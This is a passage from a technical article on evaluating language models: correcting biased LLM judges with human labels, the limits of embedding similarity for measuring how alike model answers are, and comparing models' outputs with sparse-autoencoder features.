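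Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, but those labels can be wrong. When two researchers in the field labelled 400 pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues, they gave the same verdict on only 66.5%.

### A calibration shared between targets

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is attractive because a developer could measure h and c once and reuse them for every new model, but this works only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. Self-preference makes those rates differ between models.

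Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers from any model, but rejects 90% of other models' wrong answers and only 70% of its own. It grades itself and another model, and each is right half the time. The judge accepts 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 52.5% of the other model's answers and 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 62.5% of its own. A correction calibrated on other models uses h = 0.95 and c = 0.90, so J = h + c − 1 = 0.85.

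| Model | True accuracy | Share the judge accepts | Corrected with the other models' rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other model | 50% | 52.5% | (0.525 − 0.10)/0.85 = 50% | 50% |
| Judge's own model | 50% | 62.5% | (0.625 − 0.10)/0.85 = 61.8% | (0.625 − 0.30)/0.65 = 50% |

The shared correction fixes the other model's score but leaves the judge's own score at about 62%. It also widens the false gap between them from 10 points to 11.8, because it divides the gap by J. Labelling more of the other models' answers would make the wrong figure look more certain. Prediction-powered inference has much the same problem if it uses the other model's overstatement of 2.5 points to correct the judge's own score, which gives 62.5 − 2.5 = 60%.

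Fiedler derived the general error. If the target's rates differ from the calibration rates by Δh and Δc, the corrected score is off by

(θΔh − (1 − θ)Δc) / J,

where J comes from the calibration model. In the example, Δh is 0 and Δc is −0.2, which gives 0.1/0.85, or 11.8 points.

Fiedler also tested reuse on real answers by calibrating Mistral Large on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and applying that calibration to Gemma 3 12B's. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates. The last two columns use separate labels for each model.

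| Subject | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen. The judge, Mistral, had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 21.8 points behind, an error of more than 26 points. This judge was harsher on Gemma even though they belong to the same family, so a shared calibration can fail even when the judge doesn't favour models from its own family.

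In mathematics, the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the difference was not statistically significant. A developer who shared the calibration on that basis would have got a larger error than with no correction. Fiedler therefore treats a nonsignificant difference in J as necessary for sharing but not sufficient.

Separate calibration with PPI++ did best overall, but its interval for biology still did not contain the true lead. Fiedler used a single random split into labelled and unlabelled questions, so the labelled questions may have been unrepresentative.

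### How many labels each target needs

Fiedler's separate calibrations used about 430 labelled mathematics answers and 239 labelled biology answers per model. These numbers are not general minimums, because the requirement depends on the judge's error rates and on the precision needed. The variance formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues make it possible to calculate. If the judge has scored so many answers that random variation in p is negligible, the variance of the estimate with m labelled answers is

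- (θh(1 − h) + (1 − θ)c(1 − c)) / (mJ²) for Rogan–Gladen;
- (θ(1 − h) + (1 − θ)(1 − c) − (p − θ)²) / m for basic prediction-powered inference.

For the judge in the example, the following numbers of labels would give a 95% margin of error of ±5 points on one model's accuracy.

| Whose answers | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Basic prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other model's | 384 | 146 | 114 | 106 |
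| Judge's own | 384 | 468 | 245 | 211 |

The judge saves a lot of human labelling on the other model's answers, but much less on its own. There, the Rogan–Gladen estimator needs more human labels than a plain average that ignores the judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of labels by more than half. This limit applies to a model judging itself, and here PPI++ saves 45% of the labels.

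Close comparisons need many more labels. To measure the gap between these two models to within 2 points, PPI++ would need about 2,000 labelled answers from each, compared with 4,800 without a judge. Using the same questions for both models could reduce these numbers, because some questions are hard for both.

Checking whether two models can share a calibration takes almost as many labels as calibrating each one separately. Suppose the judge rejects about 90% of wrong answers from each model. Estimating the difference between the two rejection rates to within 4 points takes about 430 wrong answers per model, which means labelling about 860 answers per model if half are wrong. An undetected difference of 4 points would still shift the corrected gap between the models by about 2.4 points. Separate PPI++ calibrations would estimate that gap to within 2.4 points with about 960 labels per model,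 so the check is worthwhile mainly if the developer can reuse the result many times.

To get somewhat more out of scarce labels, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the labelled answers make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and making a separate estimate for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The method introduces a small bias but reduces random variation, and it still assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model.

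## Measuring how alike models' answers are with text embeddings

Human labels can correct a judge when people can tell right answers from wrong ones. A request for a metaphor or a café name has no right answer, so researchers who study such requests often measure how much the answers vary. They compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of pairs of answers. In this method, the embedding model is the reader.

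*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It concluded that language models repeat themselves and one another so much that people who rely on them may come to think more alike. Later work supports part of this, but how strong the effect looks depends heavily on the baseline and the reader.

### The Artificial Hivemind result

Jiang and colleagues searched a large collection of real chatbot conversations for English requests that allow many good answers. They found about 26,000 and used 100 of them in their main tests. Each of more than 70 models answered each request 50 times, and the paper covers 25 of these models in detail. The reader was OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small.

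In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. With *min-p*, a way of choosing tokens meant to increase variety, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still scored above 0.7, and 61.2% above 0.8.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request and picked the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had given its own distinct answers, all 50 would have come from a single model. Because min-p had made so little difference, they concluded that developers would have to change how they train models to fix the problem.

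Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), partly with answers that the original team had shared. They reproduced the basic measurement, finding an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model across 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their objections concern what such a number means.

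### Time as a river

The Hivemind paper's main illustration plotted models' metaphors about time in two dimensions. The answers seemed to form two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. But a two-dimensional plot of embeddings leaves out a lot. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

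They therefore had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 new answers and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original project. A weaver appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the original ones. Claude is also a reader, so it could distort the answers too, but it can easily tell a river from a weaver.

So there was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. To summarise such a distribution, the researchers used the *effective number* of metaphors,

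exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is each metaphor's share. It equals 2 for two equally common metaphors and about 1.5 for an 85–15 split. Among the 617 new answers that committed to a single metaphor, it was 1.86. The original description was wrong, but correcting it makes these answers look slightly more alike.

The example is still weak evidence about models in general. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, time produced the least variety within individual models. People have also compared time to a river since ancient times, so they might favour the metaphor just as strongly as models do.

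### The choice of baseline

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. For its baseline, the Hivemind paper used pairs of answers to different requests, which typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison, the median was 0.11, and only about 1 pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8.

But one of these pairs might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, which share no topic or vocabulary. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, even if they came from two people who had never met.

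A stricter baseline serves as a control reading by comparing answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. For 50 requests, Schaeffer and colleagues grouped the embeddings into clusters and paired answers from different clusters. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 assign each answer to one core idea and paired answers with different ideas. The median similarities were 0.72 and 0.70, close to the thresholds in the Hivemind paper.

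| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to embedding clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Same model with min-p, from the Hivemind paper | 81% | 61.2% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas therefore count as near-repeats at the 0.8 threshold. But the Hivemind paper's pairs pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so such false matches can explain only part of the effect.

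We can roughly estimate how much. Let b be the share of different-idea pairs that score above 0.8, and suppose that every same-idea pair does. If a share s of all pairs express the same idea, then

s + (1 − s)b = 0.612, so s = (0.612 − b)/(1 − b).

This gives s = 43% for b = 0.32 and 51% for b = 0.20. If some same-idea pairs score below 0.8, s must be higher. On this estimate, a model still repeats its own idea in about half of all pairs or more.

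The estimate assumes that the baseline rate also applies to answers from a single model. The baseline came from the pooled answers of 43 models, while the 61.2% came from pairs of answers from the same model. A model's phrasing habits could make its answers score as more similar even when their ideas differ. Answers to different requests scored 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so style alone seems to matter very little across topics, though it could still matter within a topic.

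The test with the 50 most similar answers also has a baseline problem. Eight models is more than one, but far fewer than the roughly 22 of 25 that a random draw of 50 answers from the pool would include. Nobody has measured how many of 25 people would appear in the same test.

The argument for changing how developers train models is even weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's designers, which found no gain in variety. Min-p's failure is therefore weak evidence about other ways of getting more varied answers from existing models.

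### Opposite advice with nearly the same embedding

Answers that express different ideas can have a similarity score of 0.7 because an embedding mostly reflects an answer's topic and general form. Suppose someone with a mortgage asks three models for advice. The first replies, "You should pay off the mortgage early," the second, "You should not pay off the mortgage early," and the third, "Clearing a home loan ahead of schedule makes sense." The first and third give the same advice.

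Imagine an embedding with only three numbers, for topic, wording and advice. The answers might be (4, 2, 1), (4, 2, −1) and (4, −1, 1). The cosine similarity of the first two is

(16 + 4 − 1)/21 = 0.90,

while that of the first and third is

(16 − 2 + 1)/(√21 × √18) = 0.77.

With a threshold of 0.8, the two models that disagree would count as repeating each other, and the two that agree would not.

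Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries without such clear meanings, but comparing them can produce the same error. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used model scored the paraphrase's similarity to the headline at 0.82 and the negation's at 0.94.

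Cao then tested several models on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated nearly equivalent, the models placed a sentence closer to its partner than to its own negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, they placed it closer to its negation 52% of the time. Adding "not" thus moved a sentence's embedding about as far as a moderate change of detail did.

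The usual training method helps explain this. Developers train many embedding models as they train dense retrievers, to score a text's partner above other texts, the negatives. For a text q, its partner p and the negatives d, a common training loss is

−ln[e^(s(q,p)/t) / (e^(s(q,p)/t) + Σ e^(s(q,d)/t))],

where s is cosine similarity, t is a small constant and the sum runs over the negatives. Suppose the partner scores 0.8, each of 1,000 negatives scores 0.2, and t is 0.05. The loss is about 0.006, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this example. If the negatives are about other subjects, recognising the subject is enough to get there.

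Now suppose that one of the negatives gives the opposite advice and also scores 0.8. The loss jumps to about 0.7, and training pushes the two texts apart. Unless developers include texts like this, training does little to make the model sensitive to a "not". Popular benchmarks give developers little incentive to include them. Cao notes that these benchmarks give most weight to tasks such as retrieval and clustering, where topic matters most.

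Cao also improved performance on negation without retraining the models, by giving more weight to the entries that best separated paraphrases from negations.

### Swapped roles and changed numbers

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of changes in meaning. Its program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph, and writes a new sentence from it. For example, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model should place the original closer to a paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the altered version.

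The researchers kept only altered sentences that a separate model classified with high confidence as contradicting the original. Two people checked 200 of these sentences and found that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100% of them, depending on the annotator and the collection. The table shows how often the 29 embedding models failed the test.

| Change to the sentence | Altered version at least as close as the paraphrase |
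|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a broader term | 8.7% |

An embedding model that ignored the change in meaning and guessed would fail about half the time, so these are partial blind spots. All 29 embedding models did worse on the collection whose paraphrases differed more in wording. This is a problem when comparing language models, because two models that give the same advice will often phrase it differently.

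Embedding models have more trouble with numbers. Deng and colleagues tested 13 of them and found an average score of 54%. One of the 13, text-embedding-3-small, is the reader in the Hivemind paper. It scored 52.7% on the main set of questions, where guessing gives 50%. Neither Cao nor Li and colleagues tested that model, so the evidence on how it handles negation and roles is indirect.

Deng and colleagues also found signs that the rest of a sentence obscures the number in the embedding. They embedded 1,000 sentences about a shareholder's stake that differed only in the figure, and sentences with neighbouring figures had similarities close to 1. The numbers embedded on their own were easier to tell apart. Most models also answered the test questions better without the financial context.

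These blind spots matter little for metaphors about time, but much more for requests for advice or plans, where a single word or number can reverse the answer.

### Comparison with people's answers

The best baseline for models' answers is what people write in reply to the same requests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) makes this comparison using 390 requests in 13 languages, with about three human answers to each, from a collection of conversations written by volunteers. In the study, 23 open-weight models answered every request 50 times.

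They measured similarity with the Hivemind paper's embedding model, two other embedding models, and a measure of character overlap that uses no learned model. The overlap measure is the number of four-character sequences the two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either.

| Measure | Same model | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 |
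| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 |
| BGE-M3, first 500 characters | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| Character overlap | 0.275 | 0.133 |
| Character overlap, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 |

Answers from a single model were more alike than answers from different people on every measure and in all 13 languages. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, so some rows limit answers to 500 characters. The limit barely changed the gap, but it is a crude control for length. It cut short 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the human ones, so it mostly compares the openings of long answers with complete short ones.

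This comparison sets one model against several people. Davey and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that a person may hear from many people but consult a single model. Comparing different models with different people is a fairer test of whether models resemble one another. The gap in that comparison was smaller, with a similarity of 0.750 for models and 0.657 for people. Models were more alike than people in all 13 languages except Basque.

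The result for different models is less certain, because the team measured it only with text-embedding-3-small and without a length limit. Long answers may look alike partly because each makes more of the same points.

The human baseline supports Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the original comparison. Two people's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.657, much closer to the different-idea baseline of 0.70 to 0.72 than to the 0.11 for unrelated requests. The similarity of 0.750 between models is 0.64 above the baseline for unrelated requests but only 0.09 above the human baseline. This comparison is rough because the studies used different requests.

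A human baseline cancels the embedding model's errors only if those errors affect people's and models' answers equally. Suppose people split evenly over whether to pay off a mortgage early, while every model says yes. An embedding that largely ignores "not" would hide most of the people's disagreement and so understate how much more alike the models' answers are. Such errors can therefore hide a real difference between models and people as well as exaggerate one.

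### Agreement between embedding models

Davey and colleagues' three embedding models showed the largest gaps in much the same places. Across the 299 combinations of language model and language, the gaps from the two additional embedding models had correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 with those from text-embedding-3-small. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one embedding model, but the scores could still be wrong. Embedding models trained on similar texts in similar ways can miss the same differences, just as judges from different developers make the same mistakes. For example, the models in Deng and colleagues' test would mostly score a 20% stake and a 5% stake as nearly the same.

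Basque had the smallest gap on every measure. For the other 12 languages, the embedding models ranked the gaps in similar orders, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85. Their rankings had a correlation of only 0.38 with the ranking from character overlap, which was not statistically significant. The embedding models agree about which languages have the most repetitive answers, but we can't tell whether they are right.

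Character overlap is a useful check because flaws in learned embeddings can't affect it. However, it also handles negation poorly. The two opposite sentences about the mortgage share 32 of their 40 distinct four-character sequences, a score of 0.80, which is almost three times the average for answers from the same model. Character overlap therefore confirms that models repeat their wording, but not that they give the same advice.

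Checking whether similarity scores are correct requires people's judgments of the same answers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues collected such judgments in November 2026 for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers from the Hivemind project, with three ratings per pair. They rated overall similarity first, then meaning and form separately.

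Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and 0.140 (not statistically significant) with the ratings of form. One pair of answers scored 0.852, above the Hivemind paper's threshold, but people gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

With the same embedding model, it worked better to embed each sentence separately and match the sentences in one answer with those in the other. This method's scores had a correlation of 0.606 with the ratings of similarity in meaning. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 90 pairs of answers, some of them edited to vary the form. Switching to another embedding model may not help much, because two others responded to largely the same properties of the text.

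Comparing sentences instead of whole answers can also reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0% when they embedded whole answers, but rose by 9.6% when they matched sentences. Differences in answer length also grew by 31.5%, which could explain part of the rise, since the extra sentences in a longer answer may have nothing to match.

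Qiu and colleagues also calculated how close different models are to being as alike as repeated answers from one model:

N = (D_random − D_between)/(D_random − D_within).

Here D_between is the average distance between different models' answers to a request, D_within is the average distance between a single model's answers to a request, and D_random is the distance between randomly paired answers. With whole-answer embeddings, N was (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91 out of 1. With BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences, N was only 0.34. The researchers concluded that models say similar things in different words.

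That conclusion is plausible, but the formula has the same baseline problem as before. Most random pairs answer different requests, so N is high for any measure that responds strongly to topic. The same embedding distances can also make the models seem much less alike, because answers from different models were 74% farther apart than answers from the same model (0.176 against 0.101).

### Different wording and different methods

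Embeddings can also make answers look more varied than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues told their 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images. This nearly tripled the effective number of directions in which the embeddings spread, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. But the labelling model could not classify many of the new answers, so it may have missed some new ideas.

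Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because people can often say whether two correct solutions use the same method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (June 2026) had two annotators label each of 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems. The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs. The researchers then compared the labels with embedding distance and with a measure based on overlapping word pairs.

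Both measures were highly sensitive to wording. When the researchers lightly rewrote solutions, for example by changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, pairs that used the same method were farther apart than pairs that used different methods. Solutions to the same problem also share a lot of text whatever the method, because they restate the conditions and set up the same quantities. On problems where this overlap was high, both measures were much worse at telling methods apart.

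For larger tests, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by method. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs. Embedding distance could usually distinguish a set of solutions that used one method from a set that used two, but it was much worse at distinguishing two methods from three. A study that relies on embedding distance might therefore detect when a model keeps using a single method but miss smaller losses of variety.

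The error matters more when developers train on the measure. One technique for training models to solve mathematics problems rewards them for solutions whose embeddings are far apart. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters used an average of 1.96 different methods in 16 correct solutions, by GPT-5.2's count. The average fell to 1.76 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 1.51 with the embedding reward. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average was slightly higher with the embedding reward (1.85) than with ordinary reinforcement learning (1.79), but both were well below the 2.30 before training.

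## Describing a model's outputs with another model's sparse features

An embedding can show that two models' answers differ, but someone still has to read the answers to find out whether the difference is in the advice, the tone or the formatting. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) replaces the embedding's unlabelled numbers with a long list of features, each with a short description such as "casual slang" or "step-by-step reasoning". Researchers can then compare models mostly by counting how often each feature occurs in their answers.

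### Splitting an activation into features

The SAE starts from an activation x, the list of numbers inside the reader at one token. An encoder turns x into a longer list a, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ turns negative entries into zeros. Each entry of a is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that the feature contributes to the activation. A common training loss is

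‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …),

where the squared term penalises poor rebuilding and the sum penalises using many features. Some designs drop the sum and simply keep the largest entries of a.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3A + 4B and 5C. The penalty is 7λ for A and B together and 5λ for C alone, so training favours C. If C tends to be active in apologies, a person can read the activation as a strong apology. But the loss doesn't require features to have such meanings, so researchers have to look at texts to find out whether they do.

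### Comparing ten models' answers

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the study behind the Grok-4 example, Jiang and colleagues (a different team from the Hivemind paper's) used an SAE with 65,536 features. The company Goodfire had trained it on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using a collection of a million chatbot conversations. Llama can process any text, so the method needs no access to the models that wrote the answers. It has five steps:

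1. Llama processes each answer, and the SAE gives every feature a strength at every token.
2. The researchers keep each feature's highest strength in the answer.
3. For each feature, they compute the share of the target's answers in which it is active, then subtract the highest share among the other models.
4. A language model writes new labels for up to 200 features with the largest differences and merges them into at most ten hypotheses.
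5. A language-model judge checks every answer for every hypothesis, and the researchers keep differences above 1 percentage point.

For example, if a feature is active in 30% of the target's answers, 12% of one rival's and 5% of another's, the difference is 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points.

The researchers first tested the method on two datasets with known differences: 500 chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones, and a collection of film descriptions labeled by genre. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. For the casual tone, one of the top features was slang and informal speech, which scored 1. For musicals, one was "constructing or developing a creative scenario", which scored 0. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly to name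 the main difference, its answers scored 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on genres, so the features had no clear advantage in these tests.

The researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts, then repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B as the target. They also tried two direct methods, both of which had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the answers themselves. In one, Gemini then summarised the differences, and in the other, the researchers grouped them into clusters. The table shows, in points, some of the differences the judge confirmed. A dash means the method did not report the habit.

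| Model | Habit | Sparse features | Direct, summarised | Direct, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help | +46.3 | – | +46.1 |
| Grok-4 | Asks for context or anticipates ambiguity | +45.6 | +17.7 | +17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses tables | +38.1 | +7.7 | +34.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains garbled characters | +35.4 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Adds a "TL;DR" summary | – | +16.6 | +16.8 |

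Both the sparse features and the clustered direct method identify offering further help as Grok-4's most distinctive habit. Some of the differences between columns come from how the hypotheses were worded, since the sparse features led to a narrow hypothesis about requests for context while the direct methods produced broader ones. The garbled characters may come from software that mishandled unusual symbols rather than from a habit of the model.

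Proposing hypotheses for the three comparisons of this kind took 3.5 million tokens with sparse features and 25 to 28 million with the direct methods. For a comparison of just two models, sparse features took 0.7 million tokens and the direct methods took 1.3 to 1.7 million. The difference in tokens grows with the number of comparisons because the researchers can reuse each answer's features. These counts leave out the judge, which has to make as many as 100,000 judgments per target (ten hypotheses for 10,000 answers) whichever method proposed the hypotheses. The judge can also have the same biases as any other language-model judge.

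### A stronger rival and the effect of length

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared sparse features with an improved direct method on three pairs of models. They tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 new prompts, and the two methods did about equally well. This suggests that any advantage of sparse features is limited to comparisons of many models, where Jiang and colleagues had found one.

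The sparse features led to narrower descriptions. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they showed that the newer one used more pipe and hyphen characters, while the direct method found that it used more tables. Both findings describe the same habit, since the tables are drawn with those characters. A pattern search, which doesn't depend on any reader, confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

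Another pair was a small Qwen model and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the direct method showed that the copy's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Answer length can also distort the feature counts. Suppose a feature has a 0.1% chance of being active at any token, whichever model wrote the text. It will be active somewhere in about 7% of 68-token answers and 39% of 496-token answers. The method would report a difference of 32 percentage points in a habit that is equally common per token in both models. The judge may miss this because it also checks only whether the habit occurs in an answer.

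Ranking by frequency also undervalues behaviours that are rare but serious. The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts but pointed to the fine-tuned model every time, a difference of 3.4 points. A trivial habit that applied to every prompt and pointed to the right model 51.7% of the time would get the same score (51.7 − 48.3). Jiang and colleagues discarded features with differences below 3 points, so a dangerous behaviour in 2% of answers would probably never have reached their judge.

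In the last pair, a Gemma model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption did not show in its answers to these prompts, so neither method detected it, and no other method that reads only those answers could have. Detecting it might require examining the model's activations, for instance with a dictionary trained on two models at once, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

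### Grouping by style instead of topic

Sparse features have a clearer advantage for questions about how a text is written. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money, counting objects, or time and distance. An embedding model that accepts instructions did much the same, even when instructed to group by reasoning style. The researchers then grouped the solutions using only the 500 sparse features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". Solutions in one group used words like "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third went straight to the calculations.

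Much of this comes from the filter, which removed most features related to subject. Still, ordinary embeddings don't allow this filtering, because their entries have no labels. The style groups were also not especially distinct. When a language model reassigned the solutions using only the group descriptions, 55 to 75% went back to their original group, compared with 42 to 98% for the subject groups.

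The same contrast appeared when the researchers searched for chatbot answers stuck in a repetitive loop. An embedding search returned text about models losing track of a conversation, while a search using sparse features returned text that actually repeated itself, such as a French passage with "de la peur" over and over.

Sparse features also failed to sort tweets by sentiment or emotion the way people had, possibly because the dictionary covers some concepts in more detail than others. If it has many features for sadness and few for surprise, two kinds of sad text can look less alike than a sad text and a surprised one.

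### Gaps in the dictionary

A comparison can only find habits that have features in the dictionary. Goodfire trained this dictionary on chatbot conversations, and Jiang and colleagues report that their searches worked best on similar text. Their scores only partly support this. With the same settings for every collection, searching with sparse features scored higher than an embedding search on chatbot answers (0.418 to 0.373, where 1 is perfect). But it also scored higher on short stories (0.468 to 0.406) and lower on users' prompts to chatbots (0.361 to 0.412).

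A larger reader model helped mainly on chat answers. The researchers compared the Llama dictionary with one for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that, as far as they knew, had the same design and training data. They wrote new labels for 100 features from each dictionary and checked how well the features identified texts that fitted the labels. The larger model's features did better on GPT-5's chat answers, but the two sets did about equally well on biology abstracts and a mixed collection of documents. Every feature in this test was active in more than 10% of the texts, so the test gives little evidence about rare features.

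The number of features in the dictionary also matters. In another test, the researchers hid ten Croatian texts full of emojis among 990 ordinary documents and looked for features that unexpectedly occurred together. They found the link between Croatian and emojis with the Llama dictionary but not with a dictionary of about 16,000 features for a small Gemma model, probably because none of the Gemma dictionary's labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages.

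SAE training may also favour common concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. Yet the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found all the features. Goodfire's SAE apparently uses one of the three weaker designs. The percentages may not apply to real activations, but a habit peculiar to one model could easily depend on a rare feature.

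Other gaps may be deliberate. About 6% of Goodfire's features had no labels (61,521 of 65,536 did), possibly because, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". In their searches of the mixed collection, sparse features scored 0.063 on sexually explicit text, compared with 0.436 for the embedding search. On angry or hostile language, sparse features scored 0.176 and the embedding search 0.462. But sparse features did just as badly by comparison on programming questions, scoring 0.197 against 0.759. Goodfire had no obvious reason to remove programming features as harmful, so the removal can't explain all of the poor results.

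A safety team still needs to know about such gaps, because a model that writes more threats than its rivals could appear no different from them. The team can write a missing label from examples, but it needs another dictionary if the supplier has withheld the feature itself.

### Distinctions lost between the reader and the dictionary

A distinction can also be present in the reader's activations and get lost in the SAE. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far the feature list moves when a small edit changes a sentence's meaning. If a is the list before the edit and a′ the list after it, the response is essentially

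D = ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖.

A response of 0.02 means the list moved by 2% of its length. Changing 3 doses to 8 doses, for example, can leave the list almost unchanged.

Balogh also trained probes to detect negation and tested them on sentences unlike those in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe on Qwen 2.5's activations scored 1.00, while a probe on a standard SAE's features scored 0.85. The SAE therefore made negated sentences harder to distinguish.

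Adding a penalty for uneven responses to different edits raised the score to 0.91. The penalty strengthened the weakest responses in all three language models tested, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. But the penalty didn't always make distinctions easier to use. On radiology reports that differed only in the words "left" and "right", a probe on Gemma 2's features became less confident in the correct answer.

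These dictionaries had only 4,096 features, and Balogh compared features at the last token rather than each feature's highest strength across a text, so the figures don't measure what the Llama dictionary misses. But they show that testing the reader alone is not enough, because the SAE can lose information that the reader had.

### Labels written from examples

Feature labels usually come from yet another model. Jiang and colleagues gave a language model ten passages in which a feature was active and ten in which it was not, and asked it what distinguished the two groups. A label that fits those passages may still be wrong about others.

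One remedy is to test each label on new texts. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used features from Gemma 2 2B to detect machine-written text. They had a Gemini model write each feature's label from 10 documents, then use the label to predict how strongly the feature would be active in 50 documents. The label's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. They tried detection first with all features and then with only those whose labels scored above 0.7. The table shows the share of machine-written texts detected in an unfamiliar test collection when the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts.

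| Dictionary | All features | Well-labelled features only |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 81.8% | 61.3% |
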